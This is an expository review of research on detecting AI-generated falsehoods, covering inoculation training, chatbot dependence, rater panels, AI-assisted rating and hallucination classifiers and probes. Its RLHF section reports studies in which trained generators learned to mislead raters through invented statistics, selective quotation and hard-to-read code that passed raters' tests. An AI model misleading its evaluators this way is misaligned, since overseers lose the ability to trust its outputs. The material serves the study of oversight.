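| Training | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about the climate consensus | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | not significant | not significant |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.44 (best of three boosters) |

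After eight days, the text had lost about half of its effect, and the game's effect faded faster. The video started with a smaller effect but kept most of it. It is uncertain how long the video's effect lasts, because Maertens and colleagues also report that it could lose significance within two weeks. The people in the 29-day comparison seem to have taken a test right after watching, which may have helped them remember.

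The best booster for the video reminded people how to recognise emotional language. A booster that only repeated the warning about the threat left an effect of 0.26, hardly more than with no booster. Across the experiments, people's memory of the lesson predicted their resistance better than their motivation to resist did. However, the evidence for boosters is weaker than the table suggests. After 29 days, people who had read the climate text twice remembered it much better than those who had read it once, but their advantage in resisting the petition was not statistically significant.

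These results suggest that a short reminder of what to check, perhaps a week after a course on AI errors, would help more than another general warning. But the lessons in these experiments taught people to recognise a familiar false argument or an emotional tone in the misleading material itself, and a plausible falsehood has neither. The nearest equivalent would be a lesson on where errors cluster, and researchers would need to measure separately how long people remember and use it.

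In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tried to make people warier of AI as a source before they read misinformation it had written. They had ChatGPT write misleading arguments for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. In the second of their two experiments, ChatGPT's article cited invented experts and statistics. Before reading it, one group read a 301-word passage explaining that AI tools can be biased and can invent evidence, including fake experts. Another group read a 77-word correction after the article. The correction reported that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading, and it summarised criticisms of the theory. A third group read both the passage and the correction. After a one-minute word puzzle,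 everyone rated their agreement with seven statements about the theory.

The passage alone reduced people's trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning (d = 0.25, p = 0.071). The correction did reduce it (d = 0.36, p = 0.008). People who read both texts agreed with the article's position about as much as people who had never seen the article. The groups that received only one of the two texts did not differ significantly, so these results don't show that correcting a falsehood works better than discrediting its source. But in the first experiment, which used a shorter passage, discrediting AI had almost no effect on reasoning.

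Spearing and colleagues suggest that their participants knew too little about economics to find the flaws. The correction supplied some of the missing knowledge, but only for that article, so readers who received it are not necessarily better prepared for the next one.

A chatbot can also deliver the inoculation. In Szabó, Yang and colleagues' *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* (2026), 65 people took part and 61 remained in the analysis. Each person worked through four topics, including binge drinking and dental hygiene, with a different preparation for each. For one topic, they debated a chatbot called Forty, which put forward misconceptions and pushed them to refute each one. For another, they wrote their own refutations of a list of misconceptions. For a third, they read an essay supporting the truth, and for the fourth they had no preparation. On each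 topic, they then read a persuasive false essay, and rated their certainty about a true claim on a 15-point scale before and after reading it.

On average, the false essay reduced certainty by 0.5 points after the debate, 1.6 after writing, 1.8 after reading and 2.2 with no preparation. The size and statistical significance of the debate's advantage depend on the analysis. A direct comparison between the debate and no preparation was significant (p = 0.001), but a test across all four conditions was not (p = 0.09). In a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and topics, the debate's advantage over no preparation was only 0.32 points (p = 0.39). Szabó and colleagues had also removed outliers before comparing the averages, which could matter a lot if a few people were much more easily persuaded than the rest.

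Everyone read the false essay straight after the preparation, so the experiment can't show whether any resistance would have lasted. No one read a persuasive essay for a true conclusion they doubted, so the debate may have helped people resist bad arguments or just made them harder to persuade of anything.

### General distrust

People who learn how news can deceive them may start to doubt accurate news too. Studies of inoculation games had usually compared average ratings before and after play, which do not separate discrimination between true and false news from a general tendency to rate news as true or false. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five of these studies using receiver operating characteristic curves, which do separate them. The studies had tested *Bad News* and a similar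 game, *Go Viral!*. Where the true and false news items were comparable, playing the games did not improve discrimination but made people rate all the news as more false.

This kind of test needs true and false items that are comparable. If the true headlines were so familiar that nobody would doubt them, a game that made players suspicious of everything would lower only their ratings of the false headlines, and would seem to have improved their judgement. A test of chatbot answers could go wrong in the same way if its true answers were common knowledge and its false ones concerned obscure details.

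Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite a study by Clayton and colleagues (2020) in which a general warning about misleading information on social media also reduced belief in true headlines. They argue that rejecting a truth can do more damage than believing a falsehood. For example, people who reject the evidence for COVID-19 vaccines may refuse vaccination, which affects everyone's health, whereas people who believe that 5G towers cause the disease may vandalise a tower. The comparison depends on the examples chosen, but it explains why they want trainers to measure belief in true news as carefully as belief in false news.

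They also point out that a change in response bias can have two explanations. Readers may find stories as credible as before but demand more evidence before accepting them, or they may find all stories less credible. A trainer would probably need a different remedy for each. Telling readers how rare errors are might correct an overly strict threshold, but it might do less for readers who now see signs of deception everywhere.

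*Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) tested feedback as a remedy. The research team included Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, who developed *Bad News*. In the first of six experiments, 191 people played the game and then rated a new set of social media posts. Half of them also tried to name the manipulation technique in each post and received feedback on whether the post was real, whether their rating was right, and which technique, if any, the post used. A week later, everyone rated another set of posts without feedback.

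In this experiment and a second one with 321 people, those who had received feedback were better at recognising both misinformation and real news a week later. Leder and colleagues then ran four more experiments, in which they added feedback exercises to the public versions of *Bad News* and another game, *Harmony Square*. Feedback again improved discernment, mainly because players became better at recognising real news. These four experiments compared players from different periods instead of assigning people at random, so they are weaker evidence than the first two.

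Research on model output lacks a direct test of feedback. The first two experiments come close to one, although the people who received feedback also practised naming the techniques. Adding a feedback exercise after the game improved the results, but nobody did the exercise without playing first, so the experiments don't show whether the game adds anything to the exercise.

Ma and colleagues tested practice without a game. In their first study, 256 people in China either judged eight false and four true claims about COVID-19 or did nothing. Immediately after each judgement, those who practised learned whether they were right, read an explanation and, if the claim was false, learned how it misled people. Their scores on new claims rose by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and the gain was about the same a week later. The untrained group's scores did not change.

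The scores combined ratings of equal numbers of true and false claims, with the ratings of false claims reversed. If people had just become more doubtful of all claims equally, their gains on the false claims would have cancelled out their losses on the true ones. The improvement therefore suggests that people got better at telling true claims from false ones, at least for claims about COVID-19. The explanations may have contributed as much as the practice, since the untrained group received neither. Facts from the explanations may also have helped people judge the new claims, which were all about the same disease.

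*Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions* notes that researchers still disagree over whether such games improve discernment or risk making people sceptical of all news.

### Belief in the false examples

A course on detecting falsehoods has to show people falsehoods, and some of these may affect their later judgement. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) describes two relevant effects from earlier research. In the *illusory truth effect*, repeating a statement makes it easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of accuracy. Knowing the subject does not reliably protect them. In the *continued influence effect*, a false claim keeps affecting people's reasoning after they have read a correction.

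A learner might see the false claim that U.S. Highway 70 leads to Zilpo Road three times, in a demonstration, a practice question and a review. If the learner later remembers the claim but forgets the correction, "Highway 70" will sound familiar because the training repeated it, not because it is true. Contrastive pairs are particularly risky because the true and false versions share most of their words, so a learner may remember the sentence but not which version was right.

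Immediate correction lets the learner connect the claim with the right answer before moving on. According to research reviewed by Rani and colleagues, a correction works best when it replaces the false explanation with a coherent alternative. Ma and colleagues' feedback followed this principle. When people wrongly accepted a claim that the children of women with COVID-19 would have health problems, the feedback explained that health authorities had found no evidence of transmission from mother to child.

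A misleading article can still influence readers after it is corrected. In Spearing and colleagues' second experiment, people who read the correction immediately after the misleading article still agreed with its position more than people who had never read the article. Only the group that had also read the passage discrediting AI showed no detectable influence. A sensible precaution is therefore to tell learners before each set of examples that some are false, and to correct each false one as soon as they have judged it.

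In Szabó and colleagues' experiment, before anyone read the false essay, certainty about the true claim fell by 0.34 points among people who wrote their own refutations and rose by 0.24 points among those who debated the chatbot. This difference was significant in a direct comparison, but the test across all four conditions was not (p = 0.1). The result is at most a reason for trainers not to give learners a list of falsehoods and leave them to work out why each one is wrong.

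None of these experiments measured whether the training left people believing its false examples. Ma and colleagues showed that people got better at judging new claims, but did not report what they later thought of the eight false claims they had practised on. Rani and colleagues had participants judge some old items again in later sessions but left those judgements out of their analysis.

A trainer could easily measure this by showing each learner a random half of the false examples, then asking about all of them a month later. If learners found the examples they had seen more believable than the others, repetition would have outweighed correction. Until someone runs such a test, it makes sense to avoid false examples that could hurt someone who remembered them as true. Spearing and colleagues chose economics for their article partly to avoid exposing participants to harmful health misinformation.

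### Dependence on a helper

A chatbot can help people detect falsehoods by discussing the evidence with them, but they may learn to rely on it instead of improving their own judgement. Rani and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab looked for this effect in a four-week study of a chatbot helper. The 67 participants judged whether pairs of news headlines and images were real or AI-generated.

Each person attended three sessions, in weeks 0, 2 and 4, and each session had three parts:

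1. They judged four pairs on their own, two real and two fake.
2. They discussed the same pairs with a version of GPT-4o that could search the web, then judged them again. The researchers had told it to persuade people of the right answer.
3. They judged four new pairs on their own.

While the chatbot was helping, accuracy was 21 percentage points higher on average than before the discussion. But accuracy on the new pairs at the end of each session fell over the month, and in week 4 it was 15.3 points lower than in week 0 (p < 0.001). Almost all of the fall was on fake items, where accuracy (the hit rate) dropped by about 13 points every two weeks. The false-alarm rate, the share of real items judged fake, stayed about the same, so people had become less able to tell fake items from real ones as well as more inclined to believe what they saw.

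Rani and colleagues interpret this as a sign of dependence, but the experiment had no group that did the same tasks without a chatbot. People may have become tired or bored during a 40-minute session, and less willing to make an effort in the third session than in the first. They acknowledge that fatigue could have contributed. Dropout is another concern, since 28 of the original 105 people left and 10 failed attention checks.

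The judgements at the start of each session are a better measure of lasting skill, because people made them two weeks after their last conversation with the chatbot. These were 6.8 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0, but the difference was not significant (95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7). This result does not rule out harm to people's skills, but any improvement was probably small. Two sessions with a persuasive and usually correct chatbot therefore do not seem to have taught people much that they could use without it.

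Many participants thought otherwise. Rani and colleagues classed 27% of participants as sceptical of the chatbot at first but trusting later, and some of these credited it with teaching them to recognise false information. Others noticed that the chatbot had been doing the checking, including one who said it had checked the sources "for me, so I was fairly passive in this process". A trainer who judged such a course by asking learners whether they had improved could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

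The chatbot's accuracy may have made participants more passive. Rani and colleagues had already removed the six items it misclassified, so participants had little reason to question it. It was also very persuasive. People who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations. Rani and colleagues cite a study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer on their own after using an AI tool, which suggests the problem may not be limited to news.

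Conversations that include guiding questions might teach people more. In an exploratory analysis, people whose conversations included them tended to be better at detecting fakes on their own afterwards (r = 0.29, p = 0.047), though not while the chatbot was helping. But the researchers examined 21 conversational strategies, so they could expect a few correlations this strong by chance. People who were asked more guiding questions also tended to be better at detecting fakes before the discussions began, so the chatbot may have asked more of these questions when people were already good at the task.

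Researchers could test whether training with a chatbot makes people dependent on it by randomly assigning them to a chatbot that gives the answer, a chatbot that only asks questions, the same practice with ordinary feedback, or no training. Several weeks later, all four groups would judge new true and false answers on their own. If the group whose chatbot gave the answer did worse than the untrained group, that would be much stronger evidence of dependence than a fall in scores without a comparison group.

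## Training and assisting paid raters

A rater's mistakes can last longer than a reader's because they can enter the training data, and a model trained on that data may repeat them in answers that no rater checks.

### From one judgement to many false answers

Developers often use raters' judgements in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Raters judge a set of outputs, and the developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgements. The developer then trains the generator to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model replaces the raters in this step because people could not judge all the outputs that the generator produces during training.

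Suppose two responses answer the question about the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. One gives an invented title and a year, and the other says that the model doesn't know. The raters can't look up the answer, and 70% of them prefer the invented title because it at least answers the question. Reward models commonly turn such preferences into scores with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

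where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. A preference of 70% puts the invented title ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

Developers usually limit how far this training can move the generator from its earlier behaviour. Under a common form of this limit, ideal training multiplies the odds of the invented title by e^(0.85/β), where a larger β means a stricter limit. If the generator originally invented a title 20% of the time and admitted ignorance 80% of the time, and β is 0.5, it will invent a title about 58% of the time after training. If 70% of the raters had preferred the admission of ignorance, the same training would have cut the figure to about 4%.

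The reward model also scores answers to questions that the raters never saw. If the responses the raters preferred tended to contain confidently stated titles and dates, the model may learn to reward such details in general.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a generator's errors harder for people to catch. In a reading task, a generator based on Meta's Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained it with two reward models, one imitating people's judgements of similar arguments and the other imitating the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. In a programming task, they rewarded another generator for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated raters in a pilot study, who had written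 an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

Thirty-five freelancers judged the answers and ten students judged the programs, without knowing whether each output came from the model before or after RLHF. The freelancers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | All judgements mistaken, before → after |
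|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

RLHF barely increased the share of correct outputs, but raters approved more outputs. Their error rate of 58.5% was worse than chance. They had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it (558 seconds compared with 540).

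Before RLHF, the generator often contradicted itself when it defended a wrong answer. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, which removed one of the few cues that readers use successfully. It also invented more convincing statistics and quoted selectively from the passage. Its programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, but wrong programs could pass all of them. A probing method that had detected deliberately trained faults in another model's programs with an AUROC of 0.993 did little better than guessing on this generator after RLHF.

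Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that major bugs in the training setup may explain much of this. Their full analysis, published by ICLR Blogposts, found that the reward models in the reading task never received the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The training code also cut each passage given to the generator to a small fraction of its length. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to determine the answer.

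The three researchers then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They used the newer Llama 3.1, let it reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both the generator and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the restored text but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information deliberately because real raters often lack full information too, but the original paper does not mention this.

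The critique retested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the experiment with raters. It therefore does not undermine the finding that people approved more wrong answers from these generators, but it does cast doubt on how often ordinary RLHF produces such generators. Chandna and his co-authors accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. Their results suggest that this incentive matters most when neither the generator nor whoever scores it has the information needed to get the answer right.

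### Running a panel of raters

A rater's task should be narrow enough that two people would usually do it the same way. For example, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, needed an answer key for 188 debt-collection cases in Los Angeles in which the court had ruled for the creditor without a defence from the debtor. Lawyers and court staff spent several rounds revising the guidelines, which split each legal requirement into smaller questions, such as whether the complaint gives the date of the last payment. A lawyer then trained law students to apply the guidelines. Three students labelled each case independently, and disagreements were settled by majority vote.

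Agreement between students, measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 on the five requirements where it could be calculated. Guidelines for rating model output can likewise have raters check whether the source supports a particular name or date, instead of judging whether the answer is good.

A qualification test can show whether applicants have understood the guidelines. For instance, Wen and colleagues gave raters warm-up examples and checked their error rates. Such a test needs convincing falsehoods as well as obvious ones, and enough true statements to identify applicants who reject everything.

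Raters can also become tired or careless after they qualify. To monitor this, a supervisor can mix outputs verified as true and outputs containing *planted errors*, which are falsehoods at known locations, into the ordinary work. The supervisor can then estimate each rater's hit rate and false-alarm rate. These estimates need a lot of data. A rater who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has an observed hit rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so one week's results may not justify dismissing anyone.

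Planted errors also need checking before use. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) altered 34 scores an AI system had given to teaching videos, to test whether experts would notice. They later discarded eight because the experts' consensus was unclear or because finding the error required knowledge from outside the video. Experts caught 29% of the remaining errors that were two points off on a five-point scale, and 55% of those that were four points off. A supervisor who plants only glaring errors will therefore overestimate how many subtle ones the raters catch.

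Raters need enough time to use the source. Court attorneys in Los Angeles spend about four minutes on each debt-collection case, while the law students who produced Worledge and colleagues' answer key took 14.1 minutes. All 188 cases had passed the court's own review, yet the key showed that 4% had defects serious enough to have prevented the judgment and 10% should have led to a smaller award. The students also had other advantages, including a checklist, so time alone may not explain the difference. In the later experiment with the AI assistant, when time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. Raters of model output should be able to mark an item as unchecked, because otherwise the claims labeled "true" will include some that nobody examined.

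Payment can also distort raters' judgements. Wen and colleagues paid their programming raters $9 for a fully confident verdict that was correct, $1 for one that was wrong, and $2 for saying they were unsure. A rater with no idea whether a program worked could expect $5 on average from a confident guess but only $2 from an honest answer. The researchers wanted to discourage raters from saying they were unsure, and they warn against treating the confidence ratings as true probabilities. A supervisor who wants honest ratings could instead deduct an amount proportional to the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, so that raters can expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe.

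Collecting several judgements of each item reduces random mistakes, but the rule for combining them affects which mistakes remain. Suppose each rater flags 30% of plausible falsehoods and 10% of true statements, and that three raters make their mistakes independently:

| Rule | False statements flagged (H) | True statements flagged (F) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 30% | 10% | 0.76 |
| At least two of three raters flag it | 22% | 3% | 1.13 |
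| Any of three raters flags it | 66% | 27% | 1.01 |

A majority vote reduces false alarms but catches fewer falsehoods than a single rater does, because two people have to notice the same error. If missing a falsehood would do serious harm, it makes more sense to send an item for further checking when any rater flags it.

Real raters also share gaps in their knowledge, so their mistakes are not independent. One video in Dong and colleagues' study said that DNA replicates during prophase I, a stage of cell division, when it actually replicates before division begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct. More raters with the same background would probably not have helped, but the AI system scoring the videos caught the mistake.

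### When AI helps the rater

A *critic model* comments on another model's output so that a rater can find errors more easily. Trainers can insert errors into outputs and reward the critic for reviews that identify them, since they know what the critic should find. The training set also needs sound outputs, so that the critic doesn't earn rewards by objecting to everything. An early critic was CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues presented in 2024. The review of earlier work in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes its results as mixed, because it improved individual people's performance, but people working with the model did no better than the model alone.

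Shi and colleagues' own experiment, run in July and August 2026, was much broader. In it, 416 raters made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The tasks included answering factual questions, deciding whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, and deciding whether a household robot should refuse an unsafe instruction. Three raters judged each item in each of three conditions, and their most common answer counted as the panel's answer.

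In one condition, raters worked without help. In another, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested up to three answers with a short argument for each. The suggestions appeared in random order, without the model's confidence in them, so that raters would be less likely to defer to the model's top answer. In the last condition, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split each task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. Raters could edit those answers and had to supply the missing ones.

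Overall accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's subtasks. These totals are similar, but accuracy changed substantially and in opposite directions on items the model itself got right and items it got wrong. The accuracy figures for items the model got right can be calculated from the other published results.

| Items | Share of all items | Panel without help | Panel with help from that model |
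|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 65.3% | 76.3% | 83.6% |
| Sonnet wrong | 34.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini right | 63.4% | 77.6% | 89.1% |
| Gemini wrong | 36.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy is the average of the two rows for each model, weighted by the share of items:

change in accuracy = (share right × gain) − (share wrong × loss)

For Sonnet this is 0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1, or −0.8 points. The raters became more accurate where Sonnet was right and much less accurate where it was wrong. Without help, the panel was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all items, or about 500. With Sonnet's suggestions, this fell to about 280. For a developer who hires people to catch a model's errors, this loss matters more than the small change in overall accuracy.

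The suggestions shown to raters often included the right answer. When Sonnet's top suggestion was wrong but another was correct, raters who picked a suggestion chose the correct one only 11% of the time in the deception dataset and 16% of the time in a dataset about which chatbot reply a user preferred. Gemini's method was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but it filled in 96% of the answers in a dataset about cultural knowledge, so raters mostly reviewed its work.

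In one deception item, a chatbot answered a user's question about eating disorders on the assumption that the user was male. When the user then asked about their own gender, the chatbot said it had no information about it. All three raters who worked alone recognised the second message as deceptive. Sonnet's suggestions included both the right and the wrong verdict, with an argument that the message was truthful. Two of the three raters who read these suggestions chose the wrong verdict, and one of them reported complete confidence.

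Accuracy fell most on FACTS, a set of difficult factual questions, where it was 26.3 points lower with Sonnet's suggestions than without help. Shi and colleagues point out that the assistants could not search the web, whereas the versions of the models tested alone on FACTS could. Sonnet therefore had to suggest names and dates from memory, and plausible falsehoods are most likely in details recalled this way. Most instructions did not say whether raters could search, and nobody recorded whether they did. If many of those working alone did search, the suggestions may have led raters to choose between guesses instead of searching. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it by giving the assistant a search tool.

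One FACTS question asked raters to identify a Danish film director from the differences between his birth year and those of two other people. Gemini's final answer was correct, but raters saw only its answers to the smaller questions. The three raters each started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and each named a different wrong director.

These comparisons do not establish that the help caused the changes. Shi and colleagues recruited raters for each condition in separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random, so one group may have been better at the tasks. They also tested each method with only one model, so they cannot separate the effect of suggesting answers from the effect of using Sonnet. "Model wrong" refers to the model's standalone answer, which could differ from the advice the raters saw. But the same pattern appeared with both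 models, and a difference in general ability between the groups would not easily explain why accuracy rose on one set of items and fell on the other.

Developers could instead keep the raters' judgements independent and combine them with the model's afterwards. A perfect rule for choosing between Sonnet's answer and the unaided panel's would have been right 78.0% of the time. Human and model errors were also less correlated (0.41) than the two models' errors were (0.60), so a panel of people could add more than a second model. But Shi and colleagues could not find a rule that reliably used this advantage. Across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and sources, even the best rule for each averaged 0.3 points below whichever source was better on its own. The models' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.68 to 0.73, and agreement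 among raters had a lower AUROC of 0.64.

### Help that raters can check

AI help produced clearer benefits in Worledge and colleagues' experiment with court documents. They gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and then had each review 12 cases, checking seven legal requirements per case. They randomly assigned some students to use an AI assistant. For each requirement, it gave a verdict, a short explanation and quotations that linked to the relevant page. A program had already checked that the quotations appeared in the files.

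Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster. Errors fell by 62% on the balance of the debt, 48% on the debtor's address and 47% on the date of the last payment, all of which required searching through many pages. For the payment date, the published precision and recall imply that assisted students caught 31 of the 32 defects, compared with 29 for the others, and wrongly rejected about 24 sound filings instead of about 42. They therefore got better at telling defective filings from sound ones, rather than just becoming stricter or more lenient.

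The citations may not explain the students' gain, because the assistant was also far more accurate than the models in the study by Shi and colleagues, who deliberately chose tasks that models find difficult. It was right between 87% and 98% of the time, depending on the requirement, and about 93% on average. If its advice had changed the students' accuracy by the same amounts as Sonnet's suggestions did, the expected gain would have been 0.93 × 7.3 − 0.07 × 16.1, or about 5.7 points. The students actually gained 5.3 points, so the overall result is compatible with the citations having done nothing to protect them from wrong advice.

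Worledge and colleagues examined the assistant's mistakes separately. Students caught most of them but accepted some wrong verdicts on requirements that students without the assistant had judged correctly. There were too few mistakes to measure the effect well. The students were also looking for defects in legal filings, where the answer is in the documents, so the results may not apply to a chatbot's claims about the world.

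Dong and colleagues' study of teaching videos focused on wrong AI advice. Its 12 experts scored 12 videos on ten aspects of teaching, such as factual accuracy and pacing. In a second round, they saw the AI system's scores and reasons, said how much they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had told them that the system could be wrong, but not that some scores were planted errors. If disagreement counts as detection, the experts caught 44% of the 26 valid planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the sound scores.

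These rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.13 and a c of about +0.72. The experts were more sensitive to errors than the three groups of untrained readers discussed earlier, but they still missed more than half of them. The tasks are hardly comparable, since the experts were looking for a wrong judgement about a video, not a false statement in text. The experts had also scored each video themselves before seeing the AI's score. Having their own score to compare with the AI's may have helped, but the study had no group that saw the AI's score first.

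The experts rarely acted on what they noticed. They revised 21% of their scores where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was unaltered. Where the AI's scores were unaltered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points in the second round. Some of that improvement could have come from scoring the videos a second time, because no group rescored them without AI. For quality control, the experts' disagreement with the AI seems more useful than their revised scores, because a supervisor can send the disputed items to someone else.

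### Evidence without a verdict

An assistant can also find relevant material and leave the verdict to the rater. Jain and colleagues tested this on fact-checking in a 2026 paper. According to Shi and colleagues, raters relied on the AI more appropriately when they received search results and evidence without the model's verdict, but showing the verdict led them to rely on the AI too much. Jain led both projects, so independent replication would be valuable. The experiment in which ordinary readers saw Google results beside a chatbot's answers is consistent with this finding.

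The court experiment cannot settle the question because its assisted students saw verdicts and citations together. A version of the website without the verdicts would be easy to build. Students using it might be slower, since they would have to read each quotation before deciding, but they would still avoid most of the searching. The most informative comparison would be on requirements where the assistant's hidden verdict was wrong, with enough planted errors to measure the hit rate.

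Even without giving a verdict, the model would still have some influence on the rater because it would select what the rater reads. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the generator supported wrong answers with genuine fragments of the passage, which could mislead even raters who checked them against the text. An accurate quotation can leave out the sentence that contradicts the answer. Raters therefore need the whole source, a way to search it themselves, and enough time to do so.

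## Training classifiers and probes

A rater who has the whole source can check each claim against it, and a classifier can learn to do the same. Classifiers are faster and cheaper than raters, but they need thousands of labelled examples and can learn shortcuts from them. A probe uses the generator's activations instead of text and doesn't need the source.

### Classifiers that read a source

Source-based classifiers grew out of *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one passage supports or contradicts another. A developer usually starts with a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, then trains it further:

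1. Join the question, the source and the answer into a single text.
2. Have the model produce a score, z, and convert it into a probability that the answer is unsupported: p = 1 / (1 + e^−z).
3. Compare p with the label, which is 1 for an unsupported answer and 0 for a supported one, and adjust the model's weights to bring p closer to it.
4. Repeat for all the training examples, usually several times, then test the model on examples it has not seen.

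Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, used this method with DeBERTa-v3, a model designed to analyse text rather than generate it. They trained it on 21,000 examples from HaluEval and tested it on another 4,500, half of them false. A version of DeBERTa trained only on general inference tasks was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. After training on HaluEval, the classifier was right 91.3% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.977 and an F1 of 0.915. F1 combines the hit rate, H, with *precision*, the share of flags that are correct:

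F1 = 2 × precision × H / (precision + H)

Together, the accuracy and F1 imply that the classifier catches about 94% of false answers and wrongly flags about 11% of true ones. If only 5% of answers were false, about three in ten of the answers it flagged would be false.

To find out whether the classifier really used the source, Chundru and Biswas removed it from the test items:

| Task | F1 with the source | F1 without it |
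|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Questions | 0.97 | 0.96 |

For summaries, F1 fell by 24%. A detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.67 when half the items are false, so the classifier had little useful information without the source. Chundru and Biswas conclude that the classifier compares answers with sources instead of relying on surface patterns.

On questions, by contrast, F1 barely changed without the source, which Chundru and Biswas attribute to implausible names and numbers in the false answers. Length is a simpler explanation. Namjoo and colleagues' surface features, which included length, did almost as well on these questions without a source as DeBERTa did with one.

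The drop for summaries is better evidence, but it may overstate how much the source helps. The classifier always received a source in training, so removing it could have disrupted the classifier in other ways. Training a second classifier without sources would give a fairer comparison. The published scores for summaries also seem to contain a mistake, because an accuracy of 94% and an F1 of 0.96 cannot both be right if half the summaries are false. ChatGPT wrote all the false items on request, so none of these scores measures how well the classifier detects natural errors.

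Chundru and Biswas also varied the amount of training data. With 2,100 examples, the classifier flagged almost nothing and its F1 was 0.01. With about 5,300, its F1 was 0.70, which they consider enough for a usable detector. But flagging everything would score almost as well, so a developer will probably need more examples.

### What a detector can do without a source

A detector given only the claim that U.S. Highway 70 leads to Zilpo Road can get the answer right only if its weights already store the fact or if the false examples in its training data had a recognisable style. Stored knowledge is least reliable for the rare facts that generators most often get wrong, and a detector that relies on style can fail when false claims are written differently.

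A source removes much of this difficulty, provided that the source itself is right.

A developer can also use a classifier to train the generator, but the generator may then learn to avoid the features that the classifier associates with falsehood. Chundru and Biswas trained a small version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to prefer HaluEval's true answers to its false ones. Their classifier then flagged 37.7% of the model's answers, down from 85.5%. But the classifier had also been trained on HaluEval, as Chundru and Biswas acknowledge, so part of the drop may come from the generator learning to avoid features such as length. Only an independent check of the answers could show how many errors the training removed.

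### How a probe works

As a generator processes text, it represents each *token* (a word or part of a word) by a list of numbers at every layer of the network. For a chosen layer and token, call this list h. In Llama 3.1 8B, h contains 4,096 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability that the statement is false:

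p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Suppose h has only two numbers, w is (1.5, −0.5) and b is −1. For a statement with h = (0.5, 1), the total is 0.75 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.75, so p is about 0.32.

To fit w and b, the developer records h for many labelled statements and minimises the average of

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a false statement and 0 for a true one. If the statement in the example is false, its loss is about 1.14. The loss falls fastest if the training program changes w in proportion to (y − p)h and b in proportion to (y − p). Adding exactly these amounts gives w ≈ (1.84, 0.18) and b ≈ −0.32, which raises p to 0.69. Real training takes smaller steps and averages them over many statements. The generator's own weights stay fixed throughout.

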